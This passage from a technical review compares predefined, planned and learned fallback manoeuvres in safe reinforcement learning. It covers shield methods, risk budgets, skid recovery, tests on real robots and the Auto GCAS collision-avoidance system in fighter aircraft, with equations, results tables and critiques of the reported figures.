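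The search fails if none of the ten actions sampled in the current state leads to a recoverable state. If a share $f$ of all possible actions lead to one, the search fails with probability $(1-f)^{10}$, which is 11 per cent for $f = 0.2$ and 60 per cent for $f = 0.05$. The agent therefore falls back on the predefined detour most often when nearly every action is dangerous.

During training, the agent stores its rejected proposal with a large penalty and the executed action with its real reward. This matches the third kind of record in the corridor example, from which the robot learned to go round by itself. Better learning also improves later plans, because the planner relies on the learned $Q$.

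### What the theory guarantees

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the recovery regret of their planned detour is at most of order $\gamma^n$ as the number of samples grows without limit. The conditions are that

- the planner eventually finds a plan if one exists, and approaches the best plan as it takes more samples;
- the reward per step is bounded;
- the possible states and actions form a closed, bounded set;
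- the learned $Q$ is continuous.

The proof rests on a bound for each state in which the planner acts:

$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s, a_0) \le 2B\gamma^n + \epsilon_m,$$

where $B$ is the largest error in $Q$ among the states that the agent can reach in $n$ steps, and $\epsilon_m$ is the planner's shortfall with $m$ samples. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 5$, the first term is still $1.9B$, and halving $\gamma^n$ takes 69 steps. A short horizon therefore depends on an accurate $Q$.

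In the corridor, how far ahead the agent must plan depends on how accurate its $Q$-values are. With exact values, a one-step plan in cell 5 is enough, since "up" scores $-1 - 6 = -7$ and "left" scores $-1 - 8 = -9$. If the agent has learned nothing and every $Q$ is 0, all safe plans of up to seven moves score the same, so the planner would have to look eight moves ahead to choose the way round.

The proof also compares the plan with the best route overall, although the planner may use only recoverable states. If the best route leaves those states, a longer horizon cannot make the plan match it. For example, the robot from the comparison of braking and swerving needs 25.5 m to brake at 15 m/s, but only 18 m to complete a sidestep. If its predefined detour is braking, the planner may not come within 20 m of an obstacle at that speed, even where a sidestep would be safe.

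*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) contrasts Bastani's shield with a predictive safety filter, which plans the escape itself. The filter needs only a small, simple set of states known to stay safe, and its search for an escape enlarges the region from which the agent can guarantee safety. However, the agent has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

### Results on 13 tasks

Banerjee and colleagues compared DMPS with Bastani's method on 13 simulated tasks, with a horizon of five steps and five random seeds. In five tasks nothing moved except the agent. The other eight combined four layouts with two robots, one that can accelerate in any direction and one with two driven wheels. The gates in the table are openings in circular walls that rotate around the goal. The figures are averages per episode after training.

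| Task | Interventions, predefined | Interventions, planned | Return, predefined | Return, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the route | 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 32.7 |
| Obstacle on the route | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 20.2 |
| Climb a hill with a weak engine | 0 | 0 | 85.1 | 81.2 |
| Speed limit, one dimension | 0 | 0 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Speed limit, two dimensions | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Moving obstacles, free robot | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
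| One gate, free robot | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two gates, free robot | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two gates in thick walls, free robot | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, wheeled robot | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One gate, wheeled robot | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two gates, wheeled robot | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two gates in thick walls, wheeled robot | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

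Over the eight tasks with moving objects, planning reduced the average number of interventions by 76 per cent, from 90.4 to 21.3. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives 124.1 and 24.7.) The average return over all 13 tasks rose from 15.1 with the predefined detour to 21.3 with the planned one, an increase of 41 per cent. Banerjee and colleagues give the increase as 29 per cent, which is the difference as a share of the planned detour's return.

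That average is a poor summary because the tasks use different reward scales. The two tasks with a stationary obstacle account for 58 per cent of the difference. Neither method intervened in the final tests on those tasks, so planning must have helped the agent learn a better task policy. Returns with the predefined detour also varied widely between seeds when the obstacle was beside the route, with a standard deviation of 47.9.

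Planning made little or no difference to the return in the two speed-limit tasks and with a single gate. It lowered the return slightly on the hill. The return rose by only 1.1 with moving obstacles and the wheeled robot, and that increase could be chance with five seeds.

Planning the detour on the spot helped most clearly at the gates in thick walls. When the free robot tried to enter the first gate, the predefined detour pushed it back out, and most runs still could not get past that gate by the end of training. In many gate runs, the predefined detour intervened more often as training went on, because the task policy headed more directly for the goal and kept meeting the walls. The planner got the robot through the first gate early in training. The robot then often failed to reach the centre because $Q$ was still inaccurate, but it failed less often as it learned.

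The predefined detour in these tests only took the agent to the nearest resting state, so the results are good evidence that planning can beat stopping in front of a moving gate. They do not show that planning beats a predefined route around the obstacle, such as following its edge.

### What planning costs

DMPS needs a perfect, deterministic model of the robot and everything that moves around it. Bastani's original shield has the same requirement, but DMPS depends more on the model because its planner chooses whichever action sequence looks best in simulation, so it tends to favour sequences whose problems the model misses. Goodall, whose shield learns its model, cites DMPS's model requirement as a limitation and keeps a simple predefined backup because it is easier to verify.

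Planning also took 0.4 s for each step on which the trigger fired, whereas a robot that acts ten times a second has only 0.1 s per step. Banerjee and colleagues ran unoptimised Python code on a single processor core, so a faster program might plan within that limit. A longer horizon would make planning too slow again, because the computation grew roughly exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead.

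However, the horizon cannot be very short. On the gates in thick walls, the free robot did much worse with a horizon of one step than with five. With nine steps, it learned faster than with five but performed equally well in the end. These results come from one task, and the necessary horizon probably depends on the size of the obstacle and the quality of $Q$.

Jin and colleagues found a similar threshold on their grid with the blocked path. Their planner copies the learned action values for nearby states, updates the copy by simulating moves that the shield would permit, and uses the updated values to pick the best action. When the agent checked only its next move for danger, it was still going round in a loop after 30 steps. When it checked the next two, it found a way round that averaged 6 per cent longer than the shortest. Checking three moves reduced the excess length to 5 per cent but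 raised the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 s per step.

Looking further ahead is also less useful when obstacles move unpredictably. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle that moves up to one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their grids. After five steps the number rises to 61, more than the 49 cells in the larger grid. A planner that must avoid every possible position would soon have no safe cell left. In the DMPS tests, by contrast, the obstacles moved on fixed paths that the planner knew.

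### Searching for less

Keeping the predefined detour and searching only for when to start it takes less computation than planning a new one. Kim and colleagues compare Bastani's shield with gatekeeper, a method that does this. Bastani's shield tests only one starting time, right after the task policy's next step. Gatekeeper also tests starting after two steps, three steps and so on, up to a limit, and leaves the task policy in control if any of these times is safe.

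Bastani's shield and gatekeeper were both tested in a narrow simulated hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway kept coming past at twice the robot's top speed. The predefined detour was to drive into a pocket in the side wall. With Bastani's shield, the robot retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it retreated once, then drove to the goal, which was also a safe place. The task policy kept control on 87.5 per cent of steps with gatekeeper and 55.3 per cent with Bastani's shield. With the simulations running in parallel, both methods took 1.3 ms per step.

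DMPS would probably get stuck in this hallway too. To reach the goal, the robot has to cross a stretch from which it could no longer get back to the pocket in time, and DMPS discards every plan that crosses it. A weakness of gatekeeper is that it had to predict the robot and the obstacle for up to 22 s. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) notes that a planner could optimise both the detour and its starting time, but that gatekeeper is most useful when a workable detour is quick to generate.

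*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes a system that searches for a single replacement action when the proposed one would lead to an emergency stop. The system either tries random alternatives until one passes the safety check or looks for a safe point close to the proposed action's target. The emergency stop remains as a last resort. For a simulated robot arm working near a person, each method reduced emergency stops from 2.5 to about 0.25 per cent of steps. Random sampling did not reduce performance, and the nearby-point method reduced it slightly. In simulated navigation tasks, random sampling often failed to find a safe alternative, but the nearby-point method still prevented most of the stops.

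### A planner with no route into a crash

A designer could also try to make planning safe by leaving crashes out of the planner's map. Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026) did this in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* for a robot in a simulated warehouse of 20 by 20 cells. They used Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a graph. The graph links each cell to the neighbours that the robot can aim for, and no link leads to a crash, so the algorithm cannot return a route that ends in one.

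The robot can still crash because it does not always go where it aims. It slipped sideways on 10 per cent of moves. In an area where people worked, it had a 14 per cent chance of contact, which ended the run. When the planner counted only the cost of each move, 27.3 per cent of runs with the final policy ended in contact. The expected number of contacts over 800 learning episodes was 219.

Arief and colleagues' method, DORA, adds the expected cost of slipping to each link:

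$$w(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,D(s') - D(\sigma(s,a)),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the move, $D$ is the expected cost from a cell to the goal, and $\sigma(s,a)$ is the cell that the robot aims for. In the corridor, a robot that moves right from upper cell 6 might slip into the pit with probability 0.05. A fall costs 100, so this adds about 5 to the link and raises its weight from 1 to about 6. In a wider corridor, the planner would then accept a few extra moves to stay away from the edge.

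With this correction, 1.6 per cent of runs with the final policy ended in contact, and the expected number of contacts during learning fell to 12.7. An exact method that knew all the probabilities did equally well but needed 11 times as much planning work.

Arief and colleagues argue that restricting the planner's search is a more robust protection than relying on learned values. As some evidence for this, an early version of the exact method steered towards the crash, because untried actions had low estimated penalties and no further penalties followed a crash. But the large drop in contacts, from 219 to 12.7, came from the weights, because both planners used the same graph. The planners also compute the whole route, with no separate detour, so the study does not show how many of the remaining contacts an emergency stop would have prevented.

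In another test, when Arief and colleagues tightened the permitted contact rate from 30 to 2 per cent, the average contact rate fell to 1.1 per cent, but the average cost of a run rose from 22.4 to 34.0. DORA also requires a known slip probability, and all the tests used grids.

### When a predefined detour is the better choice

Waiting is sometimes better than planning a way round. In a second grid by Jin and colleagues, a gate on the shortest path opened at the third step. The agent with the "stop" detour waited in front of it and reached the goal in the shortest possible time, while the planning agent took 5 to 6 per cent longer. Going round would have been quicker if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later. Stopping is therefore a good default where obstacles usually clear within a few steps and the agent is safe while stopped.

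A predefined detour is also better when the agent cannot work out its safe actions quickly enough. Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option in that case. Stopping the robot to give a slow planner more time would itself be a predefined detour. Searching for any safe action is also not enough. In a study of energy systems that Krasowski and colleagues cite, a predefined backup performed better than safe actions chosen at random.

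Finally, planning helps little if the trigger rarely fires. If it fires on one step in 1,000 and each halt loses one step, the recovery regret is 0.001, which is the most that even a perfect planner could save. At the gates in thick walls, the predefined detour took over about 240 times in episodes of at most 500 steps, so there was far more room for improvement by a planner.

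## Can a learned detour beat a predefined one?

An agent can learn a detour from experience instead of planning one on the spot. The designer then doesn't have to foresee every dangerous situation, and the agent can react without a search. In 2008, Hans and colleagues tried both a predefined and a learned backup on the same simulated gas turbine.

### A backup for a gas turbine

The turbine's state has two parts, the fuel level $f$ and the strength $h$ of a humming in the combustion chamber, which can damage the turbine. At each step, the agent raises or lowers the fuel by 0.05 or leaves it alone. The new fuel level $f'$ determines the new humming and the reward:

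$$h' = \max\Big(2f'h,\ \frac{f'}{5}\Big), \qquad r = 4f'^2 - \Big(\frac{h' - f'/5}{5}\Big)^2.$$

The humming grows while the fuel is above 0.5 and fades below that level. A reward under −1 counts as damage.

A high reward does not mean that a state is safe here. A step that ends at $f = 0.9$ and $h = 4$ gives a reward of about 2.7, more than twice the best long-run average of 1.166. But even if the agent then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 6.8 and then 10.9, which damages the turbine.

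The predefined backup raises the fuel if it is at 0.4 or below and otherwise lowers it. The fuel soon alternates between 0.40 and 0.45, and the humming shrinks by 28 per cent every two steps until it reaches its minimum. The average reward is then 0.725 per step, which is poor for normal operation but acceptable for a detour.

To learn a backup, Hans and colleagues altered the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action through the value of the next state. The usual version adds up the rewards. Theirs keeps only the lowest reward still to come:

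$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\Big\{R(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\Big\}.$$

In the corridor, this makes the agent avoid the jump that fails one time in a hundred. The jump's lowest possible reward is −100, whereas going round never earns less than −1 on any step. However, stepping back to cell 4 also has a value of −1. The altered equation does not account for progress, so a detour learned from it could keep the robot safe without ever getting it past the pit.

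The learned backup came from 324 recorded steps of a teacher controlling the turbine. The agent did not damage the turbine while exploring with either backup, but it explored a smaller area with the learned one. The trigger estimated the lowest reward to expect if the agent took an action and then followed the backup, so a weaker backup made more actions look dangerous.

Hans and colleagues blame the short recording. That is plausible, but the two runs also used different methods to return to states with untried actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the backup. The smaller area did little harm to the final policy. A neural-network learning method reached the optimal average of 1.166 with either data set, while dynamic programming fell from 1.164 to 1.132.

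### How Recovery RL learns its detour

The turbine's designer could write a good backup in one line. It is harder to write one for a robot that must pull a block from a group without toppling the others, one of the tasks Thananjeyan and colleagues used to test Recovery RL.

The recovery policy learns to choose actions that minimise the risk critic's estimate. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two versions. One trains a neural network to output low-risk actions directly, while the other learns a model of how the environment responds and uses it to plan the actions with the lowest predicted risk.

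The critic and the recovery policy start by learning from recorded examples of failure. In the navigation tasks, a simple program produced these examples by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. The critic and the recovery policy then keep learning during the task, alongside the task policy. The task policy learns from a record of the actions it proposed, without a penalty. When the record contained the executed actions instead, the agent rarely completed the block task.

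Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an agent that ignored safety and with five earlier safe-learning methods, using six simulated tasks and ten random seeds. Their score is

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}.$$

Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the best earlier method. It was also tested on a real surgical robot arm, guided by camera images, that had to reach within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. There it scored about three times as high as the next best method, with three training runs per method.

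Agents with very different results can get similar scores on a ratio like this. An agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, and one with 200 successes and 19 violations scores 10. The ratio is not misleading in the block task, because the planning version of Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations than every other method.

These results show that a separate recovery policy can work better than training a single policy to both pursue the task and stay safe. None of the other methods used a predefined detour, so the results do not show that a learned detour is better than a predefined one.

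The recovery policy was also a weak point. In both block tasks, the version that outputs actions directly did much worse than the version that plans. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so either the trigger had fired too late or the manoeuvre had failed. The team finds this encouraging because the robot could instead call a person when the trigger fires.

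### Risk budgets that add up

Recovery RL has no formal guarantee. *RECREG* keeps its two-policy design and adds a limit $\epsilon$ on the probability that the agent ever breaks a safety rule. The rule may cover a sequence of events. In a submarine game, for example, the agent must return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

The backup learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule, with no discount for violations that come late. At step $t$, the trigger lets the task policy's action $a$ through only if

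$$\Pr(\text{violation} \mid a \text{ now, then the backup for good}) < \epsilon_t, \qquad \sum_{t} \epsilon_t \le \epsilon.$$

The budgets limit the total risk to at most $\epsilon$. Every run that ends in a violation has a last step $t$ on which the task policy acted. After that step only the backup was in control, which is the case the trigger had checked, so the probability of a violating run with last step $t$ is below $\epsilon_t$. Summing over all possible values of $t$ gives a total of at most $\sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon$.

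This leaves out violations that happen before the task policy has acted at all. If $r_0$ is the backup's own risk from the starting state, the full bound is

$$r_0 + \sum_t \epsilon_t.$$

The theorem in *RECREG* bounds the total risk by $\epsilon$ whenever $r_0 < \epsilon$. Its proof treats runs with and without task-policy actions as separate cases, but the same agent can face both risks, so the total can exceed $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 5 per cent, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, and the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 4 per cent. The backup takes that step, and if the task policy then uses up the remaining budgets, the total risk approaches 9 per cent. The designer can fix this by subtracting $r_0$ from the budget, which changes nothing if the agent starts somewhere safe.

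The budgets are tight. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 1,000 steps, an even split allows a risk of 0.00005 per step. For runs without a fixed end, *RECREG* suggests

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{6\,\epsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2},$$

which allows 3 per cent on the first step but only three in a million on the hundredth. A less cautious scheme subtracts only the immediate risk of each executed step from the remaining budget, because subtracting the whole future risk every time would count the same danger repeatedly.

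The agent also has to know the probabilities. If it does, the guarantee holds from the first step of training. If it estimates them from experience, the theory requires it to have tried every action in every state a number of times that grows with

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon_t}\Big)^2 |\mathcal{S}|,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger shows itself and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. For $H = 10$ and $\epsilon_t = 0.00005$, that is 40 billion times the number of states. "Every action" includes the fatal ones, so the agent would do the damage long before it earned the guarantee.

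In practice *RECREG* needed far less experience. In small simulated worlds, with ten seeds each, it reached the required safety level in almost all cases and fell short mainly in the larger worlds. The other methods, including Recovery RL, were less consistent. *RECREG* attributes part of Recovery RL's caution to its critic, which estimates the risk of the task policy and the recovery policy together and can therefore reject actions from which the recovery policy alone would escape.

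The budget argument does not require a learned backup, because a designer who knows how often a predefined detour fails from each state could use the same trigger.

### Regaining control of a skidding car

*Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) compares learned recovery with conventional controllers on a car that is already sliding. The controller has to bring the car back to straight driving without leaving its lane. The car counts as recovered when it points along the lane, is within 1.1 m of the centre and has almost stopped sliding and spinning. A driver-assistance system could use this test to decide when to return control.

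The best learned policy was first trained to race in a simulator, where it discovered drifting, which means sliding the tyres on purpose. It was then trained to recover from skids. The main baseline was the Stanley controller, which steers according to the car's direction and its distance from the path. Ilie and colleagues also tested a planner with a simplified tyre model. The test used 294 starting states, many of them far more extreme than those in training.

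| Controller | Recovered, of 294 | Of the 38 that Stanley recovers | Of the other 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Planner | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| Trained on racing only | 95 | 36 | 59 |
| Trained on recovery only | 94 | 36 | 58 |
| Trained on recovery only, wider range of skids | 87 | 36 | 51 |
| Trained on racing, then recovery | 109 | 37 | 72 |

The learned policies cover many more states, but Stanley is a weak baseline because it only steers. The car holds its initial speed, so Stanley cannot brake or accelerate out of a skid. The planner can change speed but recovered from only 43 states, so speed control alone does not explain the gap. Ilie and colleagues do not claim to beat the best planners that can drift, and they did not test a hand-written drift recovery.

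The count of 109 also treats every skid as equally common. Let $w$ be the share of real skids that resemble the 38 states Stanley can handle, and suppose that skids are spread evenly within each group. The learned policy recovers more skids overall if

$$\frac{37}{38}\,w + \frac{72}{256}\,(1-w) > w,$$

which holds for $w$ below about 0.91. If more than 91 per cent of skids are of the easy kind, the single lost state outweighs the 72 gained. One state is thin evidence of a real weakness, but the calculation shows why a designer should not judge a detour by the number of states it covers.

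In tests on a real one-tenth-scale car, the learned policy did better than Stanley even on an easy skid, recovering in all 30 runs compared with Stanley's 21 of 30. On a harder skid, the learned policy recovered in 28 of 29 runs and Stanley in 4 of 30. On the hardest, the learned policy recovered in 15 of 30 runs and Stanley in none. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position and direction, which a car on the road would have to estimate from its own sensors.

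### Keeping the designed detours

If the car could simulate both Stanley and the learned policy and pick whichever recovered, it would recover from 110 of the 294 states and lose none of the 38.

RLBUS, the method Rabiee and Safari (2025) present in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, combines designed backups with a learned one. Each designed backup can keep the machine safe for ever inside a small region. At every step, RLBUS simulates all the backups. The machine may be in any state from which at least one backup stays safe and reaches one of these regions in time. Within this set of states, the agent executes the permitted action closest to the one its task policy proposed, and it shifts to the backups near the edge of the set.

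Rabiee and Safari prove that the machine stays safe however bad the learned backup is. A bad backup fails in the simulation, so it adds no permitted states, and the designed backups still cover the same states as before. Once the learned backup reaches one of the small regions, the designed backup for that region takes over, so the network never has to keep the machine safe indefinitely. The network's reward is the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, and all the failures it learns from happen in simulation.

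One experiment tested RLBUS on a simulated pendulum with two designed backups, one for the upright position and one for the horizontal. The task was to hold the pendulum at 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees from upright, which neither backup covered. After 100 episodes, the learned backup had extended the permitted region to include this angle. The agent earned more reward than it did with the designed backups alone, and neither version broke a safety limit during training.

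The pendulum's motor was strong enough to hold it at any angle, so a designer could have covered 0.8 radians with one more fixed backup. With learning, the designer didn't have to know where that backup was needed. This matters more for a machine with many joints, but RLBUS requires an exact model, and the pendulum's state has only two variables.

### Correcting a designed detour

Another option is to let the agent adjust a predefined detour slightly. In Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, the agent executes

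$$a = a_{\text{guide}} + \beta\,\xi(s, a_{\text{guide}}), \qquad -\Phi \le \xi \le \Phi,$$

whenever the trigger fires. Here $a_{\text{guide}}$ is the predefined action, $\xi$ is a learned correction and $\Phi$ is the largest correction the designer permits. The weight $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the agent begins with the designed manoeuvre.

The limit makes the result easier to check than an unrestricted neural network. For example, a robot that brakes at 5 m/s² stops from 10 m/s in 10 m. If the correction can change the braking by at most 1 m/s², the robot brakes at 4 m/s² in the worst case and needs 12.5 m. A trigger that leaves 12.5 m for braking is safe whatever the agent learns. Daoudi and colleagues do not prove anything of this kind. They chose $\Phi$ by experiment and found that the agent stayed safe as long as $\Phi$ was not too large.

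The table gives their results for three simulated tasks with hand-written emergency manoeuvres. The score is the average return over all of training, relative to the best return any agent reached, so both fast learning and good final behaviour raise it. Each violation incurred a penalty of 1,000.

| Task | No detour | Fixed detour | Detour with learned corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
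| Circle between two barriers | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Reach a target among five obstacles | −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of detour kept the agent safe throughout learning, so the corrections improved progress, not safety. With five runs per method, the difference in the circling task could be due to chance. The fixed detours were also very cautious, which left plenty of room for improvement. The cart's detour pushed it back towards the centre as soon as it was 0.2 units away, although the limit was 1.9, so the detour was active on about 90 per cent of the track. Triggering the fixed detour later might have achieved some of the improvement without learning, but it led to violations.

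Penalizing agents for straying from the detour worked poorly as a substitute for a hard limit. These agents scored between 0.01 and 0.18 and often broke the safety limits early in training.

### Adding recoveries without losing old ones

The best racing policy failed in one of the states that Stanley could handle, and each further round of training could cause more such failures. In *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) describe a way to add learned recoveries to a controller while protecting its recorded successes. They tested it on simulated humanoids that have to complete a movement after a push.

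Each update goes through four steps:

1. Find a push from which the current controller does not recover.
2. Search for a correction that makes it recover.
3. Train a trigger that fires when the correction is needed but in none of the states recorded during earlier successful runs.
4. Admit the correction only if the new controller recovers by itself and repeats every protected run exactly.

If the simulated world is deterministic and the new trigger never fires during a recorded run, the controller takes the same actions as before and the run has the same outcome. This holds only for recorded runs, and the new trigger may still fire at the wrong moment in a state that is not on record.

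The table shows the number of recoveries from 48 new pushes per movement after two updates. The last column shows the results for the same corrections with triggers that ignore the recorded successes.

| Humanoid and movement | Before | After two updates | Without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU model, first movement | 5 | 33 | 46 |
| CMU model, second movement | 22 | 38 | 42 |
| G1 robot, first movement | 20 | 33 | 35 |
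| G1 robot, second movement | 13 | 18 | 21 |

The updates added 62 recoveries and lost none of the original controller's successes. The unprotected controller recovered from 33 pushes that the protected version failed on, and the protected version recovered from 11 that the unprotected one failed on, so protection reduced recoveries by 22 overall. Eight of the 83 protected runs then no longer reached the end. Li and colleagues explain that the trigger learns whether a state resembles a past success, not whether a correction would help there.

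Whether protection is worth 22 recoveries depends on how much it costs to retest the controller. An exact list of unchanged behaviour is valuable for a machine that needs a new safety assessment after every change, but it may not be for a robot in a padded laboratory.

The method is not yet reliable over many updates. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment twice for the first G1 movement, and both times the process stopped after a single update. An update may target only pushes that both the original and current controllers fail to withstand, so it cannot target a failure that an earlier correction caused. In the main run for that movement, the first update caused one such failure, which the second update happened to repair. Li and colleagues relaxed their limit on harmed cases after seeing this failure.

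### Learning about danger

Most learned detours need recordings of accidents, but predefined ones don't. Thananjeyan and colleagues used 20,000 recorded steps for the block task. About 1,000 were enough for good results, but the agent did much worse with none. Causing collisions to record them is acceptable for a robot arm among plastic obstacles, but not for a car among pedestrians.

A simulator avoids this problem. The racing policy trained for 170 million simulated steps, or about 20 days of non-stop driving. For the real car, Ilie and colleagues had to fit 29 simulator parameters to recordings of the car and then retrain the policy. A designer could also use such a simulator to improve a predefined manoeuvre, but none of these studies tried this.

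Training on more dangerous states does not always help. When Ilie and colleagues trained the recovery-only policy on more examples of violent skids, it recovered from 87 states instead of 94, even though the test consisted mostly of violent skids. Racing experience helped more, possibly because it taught the policy how to enter and leave a slide.

Learning makes a detour harder to verify mainly when there is no accurate model. Bastani's run-time check uses a model to reject bad manoeuvres, whether learned or designed. Without a model, a designer can still calculate a braking distance from a measured speed and a cautious estimate of grip, but there is no such calculation for a neural network, so the designer has to rely on test runs. The small car recovered in all 30 of its runs, but its failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, and the runs tested only one kind of skid.

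## How have fallback manoeuvres worked on real machines?

Two research teams have used fallback manoeuvres to protect robots that learned on real hardware, one in an office and one at a workbench. Fighter aircraft and driverless taxis are not reinforcement-learning agents, but they also combine a trigger with a fallback manoeuvre, and have done so for much longer and in far more dangerous conditions.

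### A robot that learned in an office

Srouji, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, trained a collision-avoidance policy on self-balancing wheeled robots in an Apple office. A person drove the robot, and the system corrected the driver's commands, so the driver took the place of the task policy. The predefined detour was emergency braking. It started if the robot, continuing at its current speed $v$, would hit something within

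$$t_p = t_r + \frac{v}{2a},$$

where $t_r$ is a reaction time of 0.1 s and $a$ is the strongest braking. This is the earlier time-to-collision limit for full braking plus the reaction time.

If the path was clear for $t_p$ but not for twice as long, a learned policy proposed a gentler correction. A planner then compared 25 commands close to the proposal and executed the best one. The policy lost 35 points whenever emergency braking followed on the next step. It also lost points for driving slowly, departing from the driver's command or passing close to obstacles. One emergency stop was as bad as about 22 ordinary steps, based on the average penalty per step that the team measured in an hour of test driving. The intervention penalty in the spacecraft experiments by Hamilton and colleagues was tiny by comparison.

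During training, the driver followed set routes and also tried to crash the robot. Braking let the policy learn from these attempts without a collision each time. Srouji and colleagues write that braking minimised crashes during training, but they report collision counts only for later tests.

The tests took place in a part of the office that the robot had not seen. In 60 short trials, a simple program drove the robot at full throttle towards either a half-closed door or a person walking straight at the robot. In a separate test, an experienced driver followed difficult routes for an hour.

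| Safety system | Passed, of 60 | Collisions in the 60 trials | Collisions in the hour | Emergency stops in the hour | Average speed in the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14 | – | 0.47 m/s |
| Braking only | 0 | 12 | 4 | 27 | 0.31 m/s |
| Braking and a standard planner | 45 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.44 m/s |
| Braking and the learned policy | 42 | 11 | 3 | 8 | 0.53 m/s |
| SAFER (all three parts) | 55 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.51 m/s |

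Braking alone cut the collisions in the hour from 14 to 4, a 71 per cent reduction, though the paper's text gives 64 per cent. But the robot never got past the door or the person. Nine of its 12 collisions in the short trials involved the person, presumably because a stopped robot cannot get out of the way. The trigger also treated every obstacle as stationary.

The evidence that learning improved on the standard planner is weaker. SAFER had one collision in an hour and three emergency stops, while the planner had two collisions and seven stops. These differences could easily be chance. The difference in successful trials, 55 against 45, is harder to attribute to chance. SAFER also needed 20 ms per decision, compared with 100 ms for the planner, which examined 2,500 commands. Without the small search around its proposals, the learned policy collided more often than the planner.

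### A robot that learned to insert a USB plug

In *SEVI*, a robot arm had to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a socket without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas above a circuit board. Before the arm began to practise, human operators steered it by remote control from near-failures back to safer positions, and the team recorded 200 of these recoveries. The team trained a recovery policy to imitate them while keeping the predicted risk low. They kept this policy unchanged during task training, because a robot would have to experiment with recoveries in the states where mistakes cause damage.

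The trigger fires if the predicted risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty of that prediction is at least 0.45. For each proposed action, a neural network outputs a risk estimate and three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe the evidence behind it. The uncertainty is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}.$$

For example, if $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$, an action with $\nu = 1$ has an uncertainty of 0.5 and triggers a recovery no matter how low its predicted risk is. If more data raises $\nu$ to 2, the uncertainty falls to 0.25 and the arm may try the action. One network estimated both risk and uncertainty in 2.6 ms, while an ensemble of networks took 8.2 ms.

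Each method trained on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the final policy's success rate over 50 attempts per session.

| Method | Successful insertions, % | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, a standard system for learning on real robots | 71 | 56 |
| SAC | 61 | 49 |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 70 | 37 |
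| Recovery policy, ordinary risk critic | 68 | 35 |
| Recovery policy, SEVI's critic, risk only | 66 | 32 |
| Recovery policy, SEVI's critic, risk and uncertainty | 83 | 15 |

The last three methods used the same recovery policy, so comparing them isolates the effect of the trigger. Adding the uncertainty test halved unsafe events. It also halved them when the team tried two styles of recovery, one for a plug that had hit something and one for a plug that was stuck. This is good evidence for the second threshold, although it comes from a single real task.

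The arm was still far from safe, with 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes. When the team added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the critic detected only 57 per cent of the unsafe runs. The arm also kept switching between the task and recovery early in training. A designer could have written a simple predefined detour for this task, such as lifting the plug straight up, but the team did not test one.

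### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

In the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a human pilot takes the place of the task policy. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system is meant to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots do this when they lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too long on something else. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, and it entered service on F-16s in 2014.

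The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* describes how the trigger works. The software predicts the aircraft's trajectory, then looks up the terrain height along it in an on-board database. If a collision is highly likely, an autopilot takes over.

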